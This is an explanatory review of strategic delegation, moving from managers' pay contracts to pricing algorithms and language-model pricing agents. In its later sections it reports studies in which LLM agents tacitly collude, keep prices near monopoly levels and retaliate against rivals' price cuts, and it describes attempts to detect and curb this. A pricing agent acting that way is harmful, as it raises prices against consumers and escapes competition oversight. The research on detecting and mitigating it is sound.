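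This is weaker support for tough delegation than it looks, because the experiment did not allow any contract softer than profit-only pay, so an owner who tried anything else had to make the manager tougher. The average owner subtracted about half of the rival's profit or, in a revenue contract, put a weight of about 0.6 on profit. Both figures are near the middle of the allowed range, and they hardly changed with the type of contract the rival had chosen. Owners who picked weights without much calculation could have produced the same averages.

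The managers' outputs provide even weaker support for the theory. Against a typical rival, replacing profit-only pay with the toughest contract based on the rival's profit should raise a manager's output from about 23 units to 40, but the estimated increase was 2.8 units. Such a contract is meant to make the rival's manager produce less, yet Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no significant evidence that it did. When both owners used the contract based on the rival's profit, each firm made about 36 units and each owner earned about 200, far below the 711 that profit-only pay should bring.

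Such erratic managers make it hard for an owner to learn which contract is best. In *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, Du, Heywood and Ye (2013) studied a market with one private firm, whose owner wants profit, and one public firm, whose owner wants to maximise social welfare. Both kinds of owner gave sales the weight that theory predicts when a computer played the manager. With human managers, they did so only if they had played with the computer first. Owners can apparently find the right contract if they have already dealt with a delegate that reliably follows its incentives.

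### A direct test of the rule

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, compared the two kinds of contest in one experiment with 180 participants at Tilburg University. The instructions did not mention firms, prices or outputs. Each principal chose a weight λ between 0 and 2, and the delegate's pay was

λ × own principal's earnings + (1 − λ) × other principal's earnings.

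A weight of 1 gave the delegate the principal's own goals. Principals could set a higher weight to make the delegate tougher or a lower one to make it softer. Each weight applied for three rounds, and the delegates faced randomly chosen opponents in every round.

Potters and Yang chose the payoffs to make the comparison fair. With neutral delegates, the reaction curves had slopes of +0.4 and −0.4. The predicted weights, 0.6 for complements and 1.4 for substitutes, were equally far from 1 and led to the same predicted earnings. A principal acting alone could gain about 4 per cent in either contest.

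| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight | 1.4 (tough) | 0.6 (soft) |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Share of weights above 1 | 74% | about 60% |
| Equilibrium weight given how delegates really behaved | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Principal's earnings if both delegates are neutral, in theory | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Principal's earnings at the predicted weights | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Principal's actual earnings | 64.5 | 44.6 |

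Principals chose tough delegates under substitutes, as predicted. Under complements they were predicted to choose soft ones, but only about a quarter of their weights were below 1, and the average was above 1 in all five sessions. The weights showed no sign of falling with experience. Principals still chose tougher delegates under substitutes than under complements. The difference was statistically significant, although the test used only five sessions of each kind. The published version, *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (2025), reports the same pattern.

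Potters and Yang attribute the result for complements to the delegates' behaviour. Delegates chose an average action of 7.3, which is more cooperative than the 6.6 their incentives should have led them to choose. Since the delegates were already cooperating, a principal had less reason to pay them to do so. Potters and Yang recalculated the equilibrium using the delegates' estimated responses and found that principals should choose a weight of 1.10, which is slightly tough.

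By the same estimates, the rival's delegate responded less than the theory predicts. At the average weights chosen, the rival's delegate should have raised its action under complements by 0.34 for each unit that the principal's delegate added. Dividing one of Potters and Yang's estimates by another gives a rise of only 0.19. Under substitutes, the predicted cut was 0.29, but the rival's delegate cut back by only 0.08. Principals who chose tough delegates under substitutes therefore acted as the theory predicts, but they chose tougher delegates than was worthwhile against rivals who responded so little.

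Studies of real companies also give more support to tough delegation than to soft. Potters and Yang cite two of them. Kedia (2006) found that executives' pay depended more on sales and less on profit in industries where firms' choices seemed to be strategic substitutes. Bloomfield (2018) found that pay based on revenue was more common in concentrated industries where firms compete on quantity, but only after companies had to disclose executives' pay. Bloomfield had no reliable data to test whether firms that compete on price use pay to soften competition.

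### Whether people cooperate more under complements

If people cooperate more under complements even without special incentives, a soft delegate has less to add. Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, looked for this difference in four earlier studies that tested both price and quantity competition without delegates. The studies were by Fouraker and Siegel; Huck, Normann and Oechssler; Davis; and Altavilla, Luini and Sbriglia. Suetens and Potters measured cooperation on a scale where 0 is the price in the single-round equilibrium and 1 is the price that maximises joint profit. A negative score means the firms competed harder than the equilibrium predicts.

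In each study, some participants saw only their competitors' combined or average choices, while others saw each competitor's choice and could see or work out that competitor's profit.

| Study and number of firms | Quantity, less information | Price, less information | Quantity, more information | Price, more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouraker and Siegel, two | −0.12 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
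| Fouraker and Siegel, three | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Huck, Normann and Oechssler, four | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Davis, four | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Altavilla, Luini and Sbriglia, two (differentiated products) | −1.30 | 0.75 | −1.88 | 0.08 |

Price competition produced the higher score in every comparison except Davis's with less information. Neither that difference nor the small one Huck, Normann and Oechssler found with less information was statistically significant. But with four firms, prices stayed close to the single-round equilibrium even under price competition, so the higher scores there reflect less aggression rather than successful collusion.

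Suetens and Potters point out possible explanations for the difference other than complements. In most of these experiments, the equilibrium price or quantity was near the bottom of the range participants could choose from. Someone choosing at random would tend to set a high price, which looks cooperative, or a high quantity, which looks aggressive. Participants who could see each competitor's profit might also have copied the most successful one, which leads to more aggressive play under quantity competition.

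Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes*, designed an experiment to remove these differences. The same two people played each other for a fixed number of rounds, again without any mention of prices or quantities. In both kinds of game, players chose from a range of 0 to 28, and the equilibrium choice was 14. They also equalised the distance from this choice to full cooperation, the earnings at both points, the most a player could earn by betraying a cooperative partner, and the steepness of the reaction curves.

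They ran each kind of game in two versions, one in which a higher choice helped the other player and one in which it hurt them. The four resulting versions match the four kinds of contest in the table: outputs, prices, arms and shared goods.

Potters and Suetens found significantly more cooperation under complements. Some pairs reached full cooperation sooner, but most of the difference came from pairs that never reached it. The reaction curves suggest why. When higher choices help the other player, full cooperation is a choice of about 25.5. If one player chooses that, a partner who considers only its own earnings in the current round will choose 17.4 under complements but 10.6 under substitutes. A selfish player under complements therefore moves part of the way towards a cooperative partner, and the pair's average rises further above 14 than it would under substitutes.

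### What to expect from a soft delegate

These experiments give some support to the prediction that a soft delegate meets a soft response, but they suggest that the response is weaker than the theory predicts. The delegates in Potters and Yang's complements sessions responded at a fraction of the predicted strength. If firm two in the price market responded at the same fraction, the most that firm one's owner could gain by softening the manager would fall from less than 7 to about 2, on a profit of 1,422. If firm two in the quantity market responded as weakly as the delegates in the substitutes sessions, the gain from a tough manager would fall from 89 to about 4.

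People may also keep prices up without being paid to. A score of 0.24, which Fouraker and Siegel's pairs reached with less information, would mean a price of 49.9 in the price market, higher than the 49.1 that both firms charge when both owners soften their managers. Ordinary profit pay is the sensible choice for an owner whose manager and rival already behave this way. Under strategic substitutes, an owner should find out whether the rival tends to back down or retaliate before offering a tough contract, because retaliation can turn that contract into a loss.

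These results come from inexperienced players with little at stake. The students in Castellón earned about €19 each for 100 minutes, and those in Tilburg about the same for two and a half hours. A professional manager with a large bonus might be less willing to give up pay to punish a rival, and a firm would have longer to learn which contracts work. But practice had mixed effects on the students' choices. They moved towards the predicted type of contract in Castellón and further away from it in two of the three Berlin versions, while the average weights in Tilburg stayed about the same.

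The principals in Berlin and Tilburg also paid nothing extra for an unusual contract. Potters and Yang leave two cases for later work, one where rivals can't see the incentives and one where principals have to pay for them.

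## Handing prices to an algorithm

A pricing algorithm is a delegate that follows a written rule, such as "charge 1 less than the cheapest competitor". Avaradi, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, describe algorithmic pricing as growing rapidly and spreading across many sectors. A pricing rule can commit a firm because it reacts to a rival's price faster than the rival can react back, and because the firm rewrites the rule much less often than the rule changes the price. Rivals don't need to read the rule, because they can change their own prices and see how it responds.

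### A fast firm and a slow one

Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows that a difference in speed alone can raise prices. Suppose that in the price market firm two can change its price only once a week, while firm one's software responds at once with the price that earns firm one the most. A price cut of 1 would win two sales for firm two if firm one's price stayed the same, but the software cuts firm one's price by 0.25, which takes back a quarter of a sale. Firm two has less to gain from a low price, so it charges 48.6, and firm one charges 47.1.

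Both firms gain, as when one owner softened a manager, with firm two earning 1,429 and firm one 1,473. Here, though, nobody's goals differ from the owner's, and firm two is softer only because it is slow to change its price. A smaller difference in speed has a smaller effect. If firm one can change its price every 15 minutes and firm two every hour, firm two charges 48.1.

Each firm would rather change prices faster than its rival, but even being slower is better than moving at the same speed. Brown and MacKay therefore find that firms will choose different pricing frequencies if they can. Sellers can buy speed cheaply. In a 2021 letter to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown noted that one supplier charged $249 a month for software that reacted within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly changes.

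Reacting fast is a disadvantage in the quantity market, where the slow firm becomes the Stackelberg leader and earns 800, while the fast firm earns 400.

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They kept the retailers anonymous in the results. Two could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily in the early morning, and two changed them weekly, just after midnight on Sunday.

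In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its price for the same product about 0.8 more times (13 per cent) than when the weekly retailer could have changed the price but didn't. The second fastest made 0.3 more changes (34 per cent). This suggests that the fast retailers were following the weekly one, although a delay of two or three days is long for software that can act within an hour.

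The same products cost about 10 per cent more at the daily retailer than at the fastest one, and about 30 per cent more at the weekly retailers. The direction fits the theory, but the gap is much larger than in the price market, where the slow firm charges only 3 per cent more than the fast one. With five retailers, it is hard to separate the effect of speed from other differences, such as delivery or customer loyalty. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the data and estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and lowered consumer surplus by 4 per cent. Nobody observed these retailers pricing at equal speeds, so the estimate depends on the model.

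### Two rules that respond to each other

If both firms in the price market used fast software that followed their ordinary reaction curves, prices would settle at 46.7. But either firm could then earn more by setting its own price at 48.6, because the other's software would raise its price too, by a smaller amount. Brown and MacKay conclude that the ordinary competitive prices are not an equilibrium once any firm's algorithm depends on a rival's price.

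Suppose instead that each firm starts at 50 and cuts its price by 1 for every 3 that the rival cuts. Each firm's best price is then 50, and each earns 1,500. If both firms start at 60 and match each other's cuts in full, neither gains by moving away from 60. MacKay and Brown point out that a competition authority could read such rules and still not know whether they were harmful. The rules for 50 and 60 have the same form, and only a detailed estimate of demand would show how close the resulting price is to the collusive one.

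Badly chosen pricing rules can also keep prices from stabilizing. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the price of a book about flies reached nearly $24 million.

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, ask which pricing rules firms will choose if each can occasionally rewrite its own. Their simplest case has only two prices, which would be 46.7 and 60 in the price market. Each firm then has four possible rules: always charging the low price, always charging the high price, matching the rival's price, or charging the opposite of the rival's price.

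Suppose firm one always charges 46.7. Firm two can adopt a rule of matching firm one's price without losing profit, since it would charge 46.7 against this rule anyway. When firm one can next rewrite its rule, its rival will match any price it sets. Its best choice is to match too, starting from 60, and both firms then earn 1,600. Lamba and Zhuk find that the high price is the only equilibrium outcome here for standard forms of demand, including straight-line demand. With more possible prices, both firms still earn more than under ordinary competition, and at least one eventually earns close to its share of monopoly profit or more.

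This result is stronger than that of the theory of tacit collusion, because firms in an ordinary repeated game might also charge the competitive price forever. It depends partly on which strategies Lamba and Zhuk allow. When they let firms respond to the whole history of play, many more outcomes are possible, including conflict. They also assume that a firm can work out its rival's rule quickly and at almost no cost. That is plausible if the rule depends only on one competitor's price, but less plausible if it also depends on stock levels, the weather and demand forecasts.

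### One firm that forces prices up

In both of these models, the firms have some reason to go along with high prices. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, removes most of that reason. In its model, only one firm has an algorithm, and its rival is too short-sighted for tacit collusion because it chooses the price that earns the most in the current period.

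The algorithm must both react quickly and stay committed to its rule. Suppose that firm one in the price market adopts this rule: charge 58.6 if firm two charges 62.5, and otherwise charge 35 + p₂/4, its ordinary best response. At any price other than 62.5, firm two can earn at most 1,429, by charging 48.6. It earns the same at 62.5, so it has no reason to charge anything else. Firm one then earns 1,748, more than the 1,600 it would earn under full collusion.

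The threat works because the algorithm undercuts firm two before firm two can react. Firm one's commitment to the rule keeps it from cutting its price to 50.6 once firm two has set its own at 62.5, even though doing so could earn firm one 1,876. Firm two would expect that price cut if firm one could easily rewrite the rule.

| Price market | Firm one's price | Firm two's price | Firm one's profit | Firm two's profit | Consumer surplus |
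|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 46.7 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 2,844 |
| Firm one reacts at once, without lasting commitment | 47.1 | 48.6 | 1,473 | 1,429 | 2,720 |
| Each cuts 1 for every 3 the other cuts, starting from 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Firm one coerces firm two | 58.6 | 62.5 | 1,748 | 1,429 | 1,567 |
| Full collusion | 60 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

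Customers are slightly worse off under coercion than under full collusion. Brown and MacKay's own example gives a similar result. The competitive price is 1 and the collusive price is 2, but under coercion the firm with the algorithm charges 1.93 and its rival charges 2.15. Profit for the firm with the algorithm rises from 0.75 to 1.21, compared with 1 under collusion.

These figures are for a very patient firm that reacts instantly and never rewrites its rule. If the firm in Brown and MacKay's example never rewrites its rule but reacts more slowly, it still earns more than its collusive share if its reaction is in force for more than about half of the time between the rival's price changes.

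The main model also assumes that the rival knows how the algorithm will respond. In an extension, the rival sees only its own prices and profits and gradually moves towards whichever price earns more. Prices still end up above the competitive level, because whenever the rival tries a lower price, the algorithm cuts its price too, so the lower price looks unprofitable. Unlike a secret pay contract, the algorithm can therefore influence a rival that knows nothing about it.

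### How fast an algorithm should learn

Many algorithms set prices by learning instead of following a fixed rule. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that choose only how fast their algorithms learn. A faster algorithm takes bigger steps towards prices that currently earn more. The algorithms are not designed to influence each other.

At each moment, each algorithm charges a high price with some probability and a low price otherwise. The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so both algorithms end up charging it. But the speed of learning affects the profits the firms earn along the way. In the paper's example, the payoffs are as follows, with firm one's first.

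| | Firm two charges the high price | Firm two charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm one charges the high price | 8 and 8 | −3 and 9 |
| Firm one charges the low price | 9 and −3 | −1 and −1 |

Switching to the low price gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low. Cutting prices therefore becomes more attractive as the rival cuts, which makes the decisions strategic complements. If x and y are the two firms' probabilities of charging the high price, firm one's probability falls at the rate

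½ × firm one's learning speed × (2 − y),

and firm two's falls in the same way with x in place of y. A faster algorithm for firm one lowers x sooner, and this makes y fall faster too.

Suppose both probabilities start at 0.9 and firm two's learning speed is 1. Firm one's best speed is then about 0.91. Learning faster would let it undercut firm two sooner, but firm two would also start cutting its price sooner. When both firms choose their speeds, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses about 0.48. The algorithms then take about 2.5 units of time to reach the low price, compared with 1.2 when both speeds are 1. Each firm's average profit, with earlier profits counted more heavily, is 4.3 instead of 2.5. Prices still end at the competitive level, where each firm earns −1.

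Under strategic substitutes, a firm gains more from cutting its price when its rival's price is high. If firm one learns faster and its price falls sooner, firm two has less reason to cut and does so more slowly. Each firm therefore always wants to learn faster, so there is no equilibrium unless the technology has a top speed, which both firms would choose.

As before, the price market has strategic complements and the quantity market has strategic substitutes. In the price market, for example, a firm that cuts its price from 60 to 46.7 gains 178 if its rival charges 60 and 356 if its rival charges 46.7.

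Complements do not guarantee that slow learning is profitable, however. A firm that undercuts its rival must also stand to lose a lot if the rival cuts its price too. In the example, this loss is 10 (from 9 to −1), five times the gain of 2 from matching a low price. When gains are in the same proportion as in the example, the theorem requires this ratio to be at least about 3.7. In the price market it is only 1, so the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium with slow learning there. The profits from slow learning also depend on prices starting high, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave the choice of starting prices to later work.

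### Algorithms that learn to collude

Earlier research on pricing algorithms was mostly about collusion that the algorithms learn on their own. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported simulations in which programs learned to charge high prices without anyone instructing them to. If one program cut its price, the others punished it and then gradually returned to high prices. Lamba and Zhuk quote the finding that this pattern persisted when firms had different costs or demand, when the number of firms changed and when there was uncertainty.

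Under commitment, a firm selects a rule or a learning speed because of its effect on the rival, whereas in Calvano and colleagues' simulations of learned collusion, the programs found the punishments by trial and error. Learned collusion breaks down if a rival that cares only about current profit replaces one of the programs. The threat of a price war next week does not restrain such a rival, but a committed response within the current period does.

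Learning programs do not always collude. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, say that theorists have not agreed on whether these programs will collude, and that some combinations of algorithms strengthen competition.

### An experiment with pricing rules

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) studied the rules people choose when a website helps write them. They recruited participants online and analysed 483 pairs of sellers. In each period, a customer bought one unit from whichever seller was cheaper, at a price from 2 to 10. Each seller chose a starting price, a response to winning the last sale and a response to losing it. The rules then ran unchanged for 50 periods. Each pair played five times, and sellers could revise their rules between games.

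The competitive price was 2, but sellers who designed their own rules without help reached an average of 3.43. A short message warning against price wars raised this by 0.70. The largest increase, 1.85, came when the website also recommended matching the other seller from a starting price of 10 and offered a button that filled in this rule. About 40 per cent of the rules in that group were matching rules, compared with 8 per cent among sellers without help. Access to a chatbot that gave neutral advice made no significant difference. Some language models that wrote their own rules reached higher prices than people.

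The button worked partly because both sellers had it. When Hillenbrand and colleagues replayed the first game's rules against those of sellers who had received no help, the increase was only 0.63. So a firm that adopts a soft rule alone can't count on the prices that two firms with the same software supplier might reach. The experiment doesn't cleanly test commitment, because sellers could not see each other's rules before choosing their own.

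### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. According to Harrington (2024), German stations widely adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems.

Nobody published a list of the stations that used such software, so the four researchers had to infer which ones did. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain that they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to competitors, oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

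Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as an instrument, because a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, and the effect was much stronger where a station had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Stations in the markets where all had adopted also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

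In the price market, a difference in speed raises the slow firm's margin by 7 per cent and the fast firm's by 2 per cent, so it would not produce a 40 per cent rise. Two matching rules or learned collusion could, and the response to price cuts fits both. The data are not enough to tell which one did, partly because the researchers did not know which stations used the same supplier. They also identified adoption partly by faster reactions to competitors, so they may have missed stations whose software behaved differently.

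There is some field evidence on speed alone. Brown and MacKay cite a 2025 study by Byrne and colleagues of a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer see and respond to rivals' prices quickly. The study found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices.

### What the law covers

Competition law in the United States and Europe forbids competitors to agree on prices, with or without software. Independent use of an algorithm is much harder to challenge. Clark and Ershov wrote in June 2023 that adopting pricing software unilaterally would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, because authorities look for communication between firms, not just high prices. The economist Mallesh Pai makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), saying that regulators find it hard to intervene without a threat or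 an agreement.

American cases have therefore concentrated on competitors that share a supplier. Tenants filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department later sued the company too. The plaintiffs claim that RealPage acted as a hub through which landlords coordinated. A similar class action accused Las Vegas hotels of coordinating through software called Rainmaker, but the hotels won on appeal in August 2025. The Cato Institute (2026) discusses both tools and argues that software can help cartels by making cheating easier to detect.

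The American case closest to coercion is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 suit against Amazon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the commission alleges that Amazon used an algorithm to find products on which rivals tended to match its prices, then raised those prices and kept them up once the rivals followed. Amazon rejects the allegations, and the case was ongoing when the article appeared.

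Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, argues that American courts should be more willing to treat tacit coordination as an agreement, since algorithms make such coordination more likely. Fisher is a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement. Fisher (2025) also presents the other side's arguments that software can bring rents down faster in a recession, and that better forecasts may tempt cartel members to undercut each other when they expect high demand.

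Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm grew, firms might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and that the law might cover software suppliers too. Clark and Ershov still described these as possible reforms in 2023. A firm that wants to rely on the distinction between independent and shared software should check for later rules and rulings on both sides of the Atlantic.

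MacKay and Brown suggest limiting how quickly firms can react to rivals, or making all firms change prices on the same schedule, such as once a day. In the price market, a common schedule would bring prices back down from 48.6 and 47.1 to 46.7 if neither firm could commit to a rule for longer than a day. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. Such a test would have to record prices throughout the simulation, because the slow learners studied by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues charge high prices for a long time before reaching the competitive price.

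## Giving a language model a price to set or a deal to strike

A language-model agent takes its goals from written instructions, so a principal can write "protect our margins" or "don't accept the first offer" instead of working out a bonus formula or a pricing rule. Such an instruction can have the same effect as a distorted goal only if it changes the agent's conduct in a predictable direction and the rival responds to the change. Researchers have tested the first condition much more than the second.

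### Two prompts for the same job

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round an agent saw its cost, both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. It could not see the demand curve or send messages, and nobody told it that its competitor was a program. Each unit cost the firm 1. Two profit-maximising firms would each charge 1.47 in a one-round game, and a single owner of both would charge 1.92.

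Every prompt made long-run profit the agent's top priority. One version, P1, added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, P2, invited risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

With GPT-4, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. P2 agents averaged 1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks. P1 agents charged significantly more, sometimes above 1.92, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. P2's remark about lower prices did not give its agents knowledge that P1 agents lacked, since all agents with either prompt said yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor sells more. Their written plans differed in emphasis, with P1 agents writing more about holding prices and P2 agents more about undercutting.

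The wording of the prompt also affected profits in auctions. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for an item that both valued equally, with the winner paying its own bid. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the agents were told that lower bids mean lower payments, compared with 0.6 per cent when they were told that higher bids win more often.

Prices in this market are strategic complements. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a firm maximising its current profit would cut its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each 1 that a rival cuts. The rule therefore favours a soft agent. With Fish and colleagues' demand formula, an owner acting alone against a profit-maximising rival does best with an agent that charges 1.64, because the rival then charges 1.55. As in the price market, most of the benefit goes to the rival,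 whose profit per round rises to 29.5, while the owner's rises from 22.3 to 23.7.

P1 therefore looks like the soft instruction that the theory recommends, but the effect of a written instruction is harder to control than that of an incentive weight. Fish and colleagues also tried a version of P2 saying that earlier profit is always better than later profit. This should have made the agents tougher, because an impatient firm has less reason to keep prices high. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under P2. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

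The result found with GPT-4 also holds for GPT-5.2. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran P1 on the newer model and found an average price of 1.79. Profits averaged 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under a single owner.

### When the two firms use different agents

When one firm used P1 and the other P2, the P1 agent charged more and earned less than its rival. It charged less than it did against another P1 agent.

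In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found a similar pattern when the firms had the same prompt but different models. Four sellers competed on price for 200 rounds, each using the cheapest model from one of four providers. When every seller used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. They captured 72 per cent with Google's Gemini and 24 per cent with DeepSeek. With OpenAI's GPT they captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

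Gemini opened at the highest price, and mixed markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. But it earned less in those mixed markets than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A seller would therefore want its competitors to use Gemini, just as each owner in the price market would rather the other owner be the one to soften its manager.

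Neither experiment shows that the higher-priced agent was a bad choice for its firm. A soft delegate is expected to earn less than its rival. The owner of the P1 agent needs to know whether P2 would have earned more against the same rival, which might have charged less if it had faced P2.

### Wording, payoffs and what the agent sees

The same prompt can make one model a soft delegate and another a tough one. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but both sets of prices were lower than with GPT-4. Only about 5 per cent of P1 runs ended above the monopoly price, and the average P2 price was below the competitive one. A principal who tested P2 on GPT-4 and then switched to the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1 would have turned a soft delegate into a slightly tough one without changing the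 prompt.

Garra then tried three ways of bringing prices down. The first warned the agents in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second left the prompt unchanged but deducted a penalty from the profits that the agents saw. The penalty grew the longer prices stayed above the competitive level and the further above it they were. The third added another seller that charged random prices around the old competitive price.

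| Treatment | Average price with P1 | Average price with P2 | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The penalty is the closest of these to an incentive weight, because it changes what the agent earns without changing its instructions. It brought P1 prices nearer to the competitive level than the warning did, although Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they had noticed a regulator. This suggests that a principal can change an agent's conduct more dependably by altering the profit figures the agent sees than by adding adjectives to its prompt. With only seven runs for each prompt and treatment, the difference between the warning and the penalty could be due to chance.

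The way a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied firms selling identical goods, where the cheaper firm gets every customer and competition should push the price down to cost. Agents that saw the full record of both firms' prices and posted a new price every round could keep prices high. A second kind of agent saw a summary of its past results and, once every 25 rounds, chose how likely it was to charge each possible price. Two such agents moved towards the competitive price, because after each failed attempt at a high price they made lower prices more likely.

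The second arrangement costs less to run because it calls the model less often, so a firm might adopt it just to save money and get a tougher delegate as a side effect. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agent, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, with both prices staying above cost. They conclude that anyone auditing pricing agents has to look at how firms deploy them as well as at the prompts and models. Similarly, a rival that could read a firm's prompt could not tell from the prompt alone how the agent would behave.

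### Soft instructions, threats and poor optimisation

Two language-model agents might keep prices high because their instructions make them soft, because each would answer a price cut with cuts of its own, or because they are bad at finding the most profitable price. The reason matters to a principal choosing a delegate. If a rival's agent keeps its price high whatever others charge, its reaction curve is flat, so a soft delegate loses sales without leading the rival to raise its price.

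Fish and colleagues found evidence that wording directly affects prices. They returned to earlier points in their runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039, or about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents' prices also tended to follow the competitor's previous price, more strongly with P1 than with P2. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with rewards and punishments.

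Tran and Yu point out that prices also move together when firms merely respond to each other in their own short-term interest. They had an agent based on the small model gpt-oss-20b consider only current profit, which removes any reason to punish, and still found the same kind of correlation.

Tran and Yu's own test copies a running market and forces one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round. If both firms charge 1.81, for example, that agent might have to charge 1.63. The rival's response is the difference between its next price in the copy and in the original. They count this response as punishment only if it is larger than a profit-maximising firm's would be and the price cut is unprofitable.

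They applied this test to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, before and after *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to repeat choices that earned more. They also tested GPT-5.2 without further training.

| Agent | Price when paired with itself | Rival's cut in response to a cut of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | Far above monopoly | 0.00 |
| Trained against copies of itself | About competitive | 0.00 |
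| Trained against a rival that copies its last price | Just above monopoly | 0.00 |
| Trained against a rival that keeps undercutting | Just above monopoly | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Near monopoly in 2 of 8 sessions | 1.01 |
| A firm maximising current profit, for comparison | Competitive | about 0.4 |

The untrained model optimised poorly, setting prices so high that it earned only 13 per cent of competitive profit. Other untrained models set far less extreme prices, but when Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should make no difference, six out of seven pricing agents changed their relative prices.

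The third and fourth agents in the table charge almost the same price, about twice their cost, and earn about 1.5 times competitive profit. The third had only learned not to provoke others. A rival that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains 0.39 of a round's competitive profit against the third agent but loses 0.18 against the fourth. The fourth had learned to match its rival's last price because doing so was profitable against a cheater. As a side effect, this protects high prices when the agent meets a copy of itself. The protection is weak, since price cuts of up to 5 per cent are still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced it.

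A profit-maximising delegate is the best choice against the agents that never respond. Against an agent that matches every price change, including increases, a softer delegate helps far more than it does against an ordinary profit-maximiser, as with the earlier price-matching rules.

A principal can't learn from prices alone, or from the agent's written reasoning, which kind of rival it faces. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and matched price cuts. Other models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses and never retaliated. A firm could find out by briefly changing its own price and watching what happens, but without a copy of the market it would have to separate the rival's response from other changes.

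The three explanations do not cover every case. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show that two pricing strategies can be best responses to each other and lead to near-monopoly prices even though neither contains an explicit threat. They question the standard view that high prices require either threats or a seller's failure to optimise. So an agent that passes Tran and Yu's test without punishing anyone has not necessarily made a mistake.

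### Agents that choose quantities

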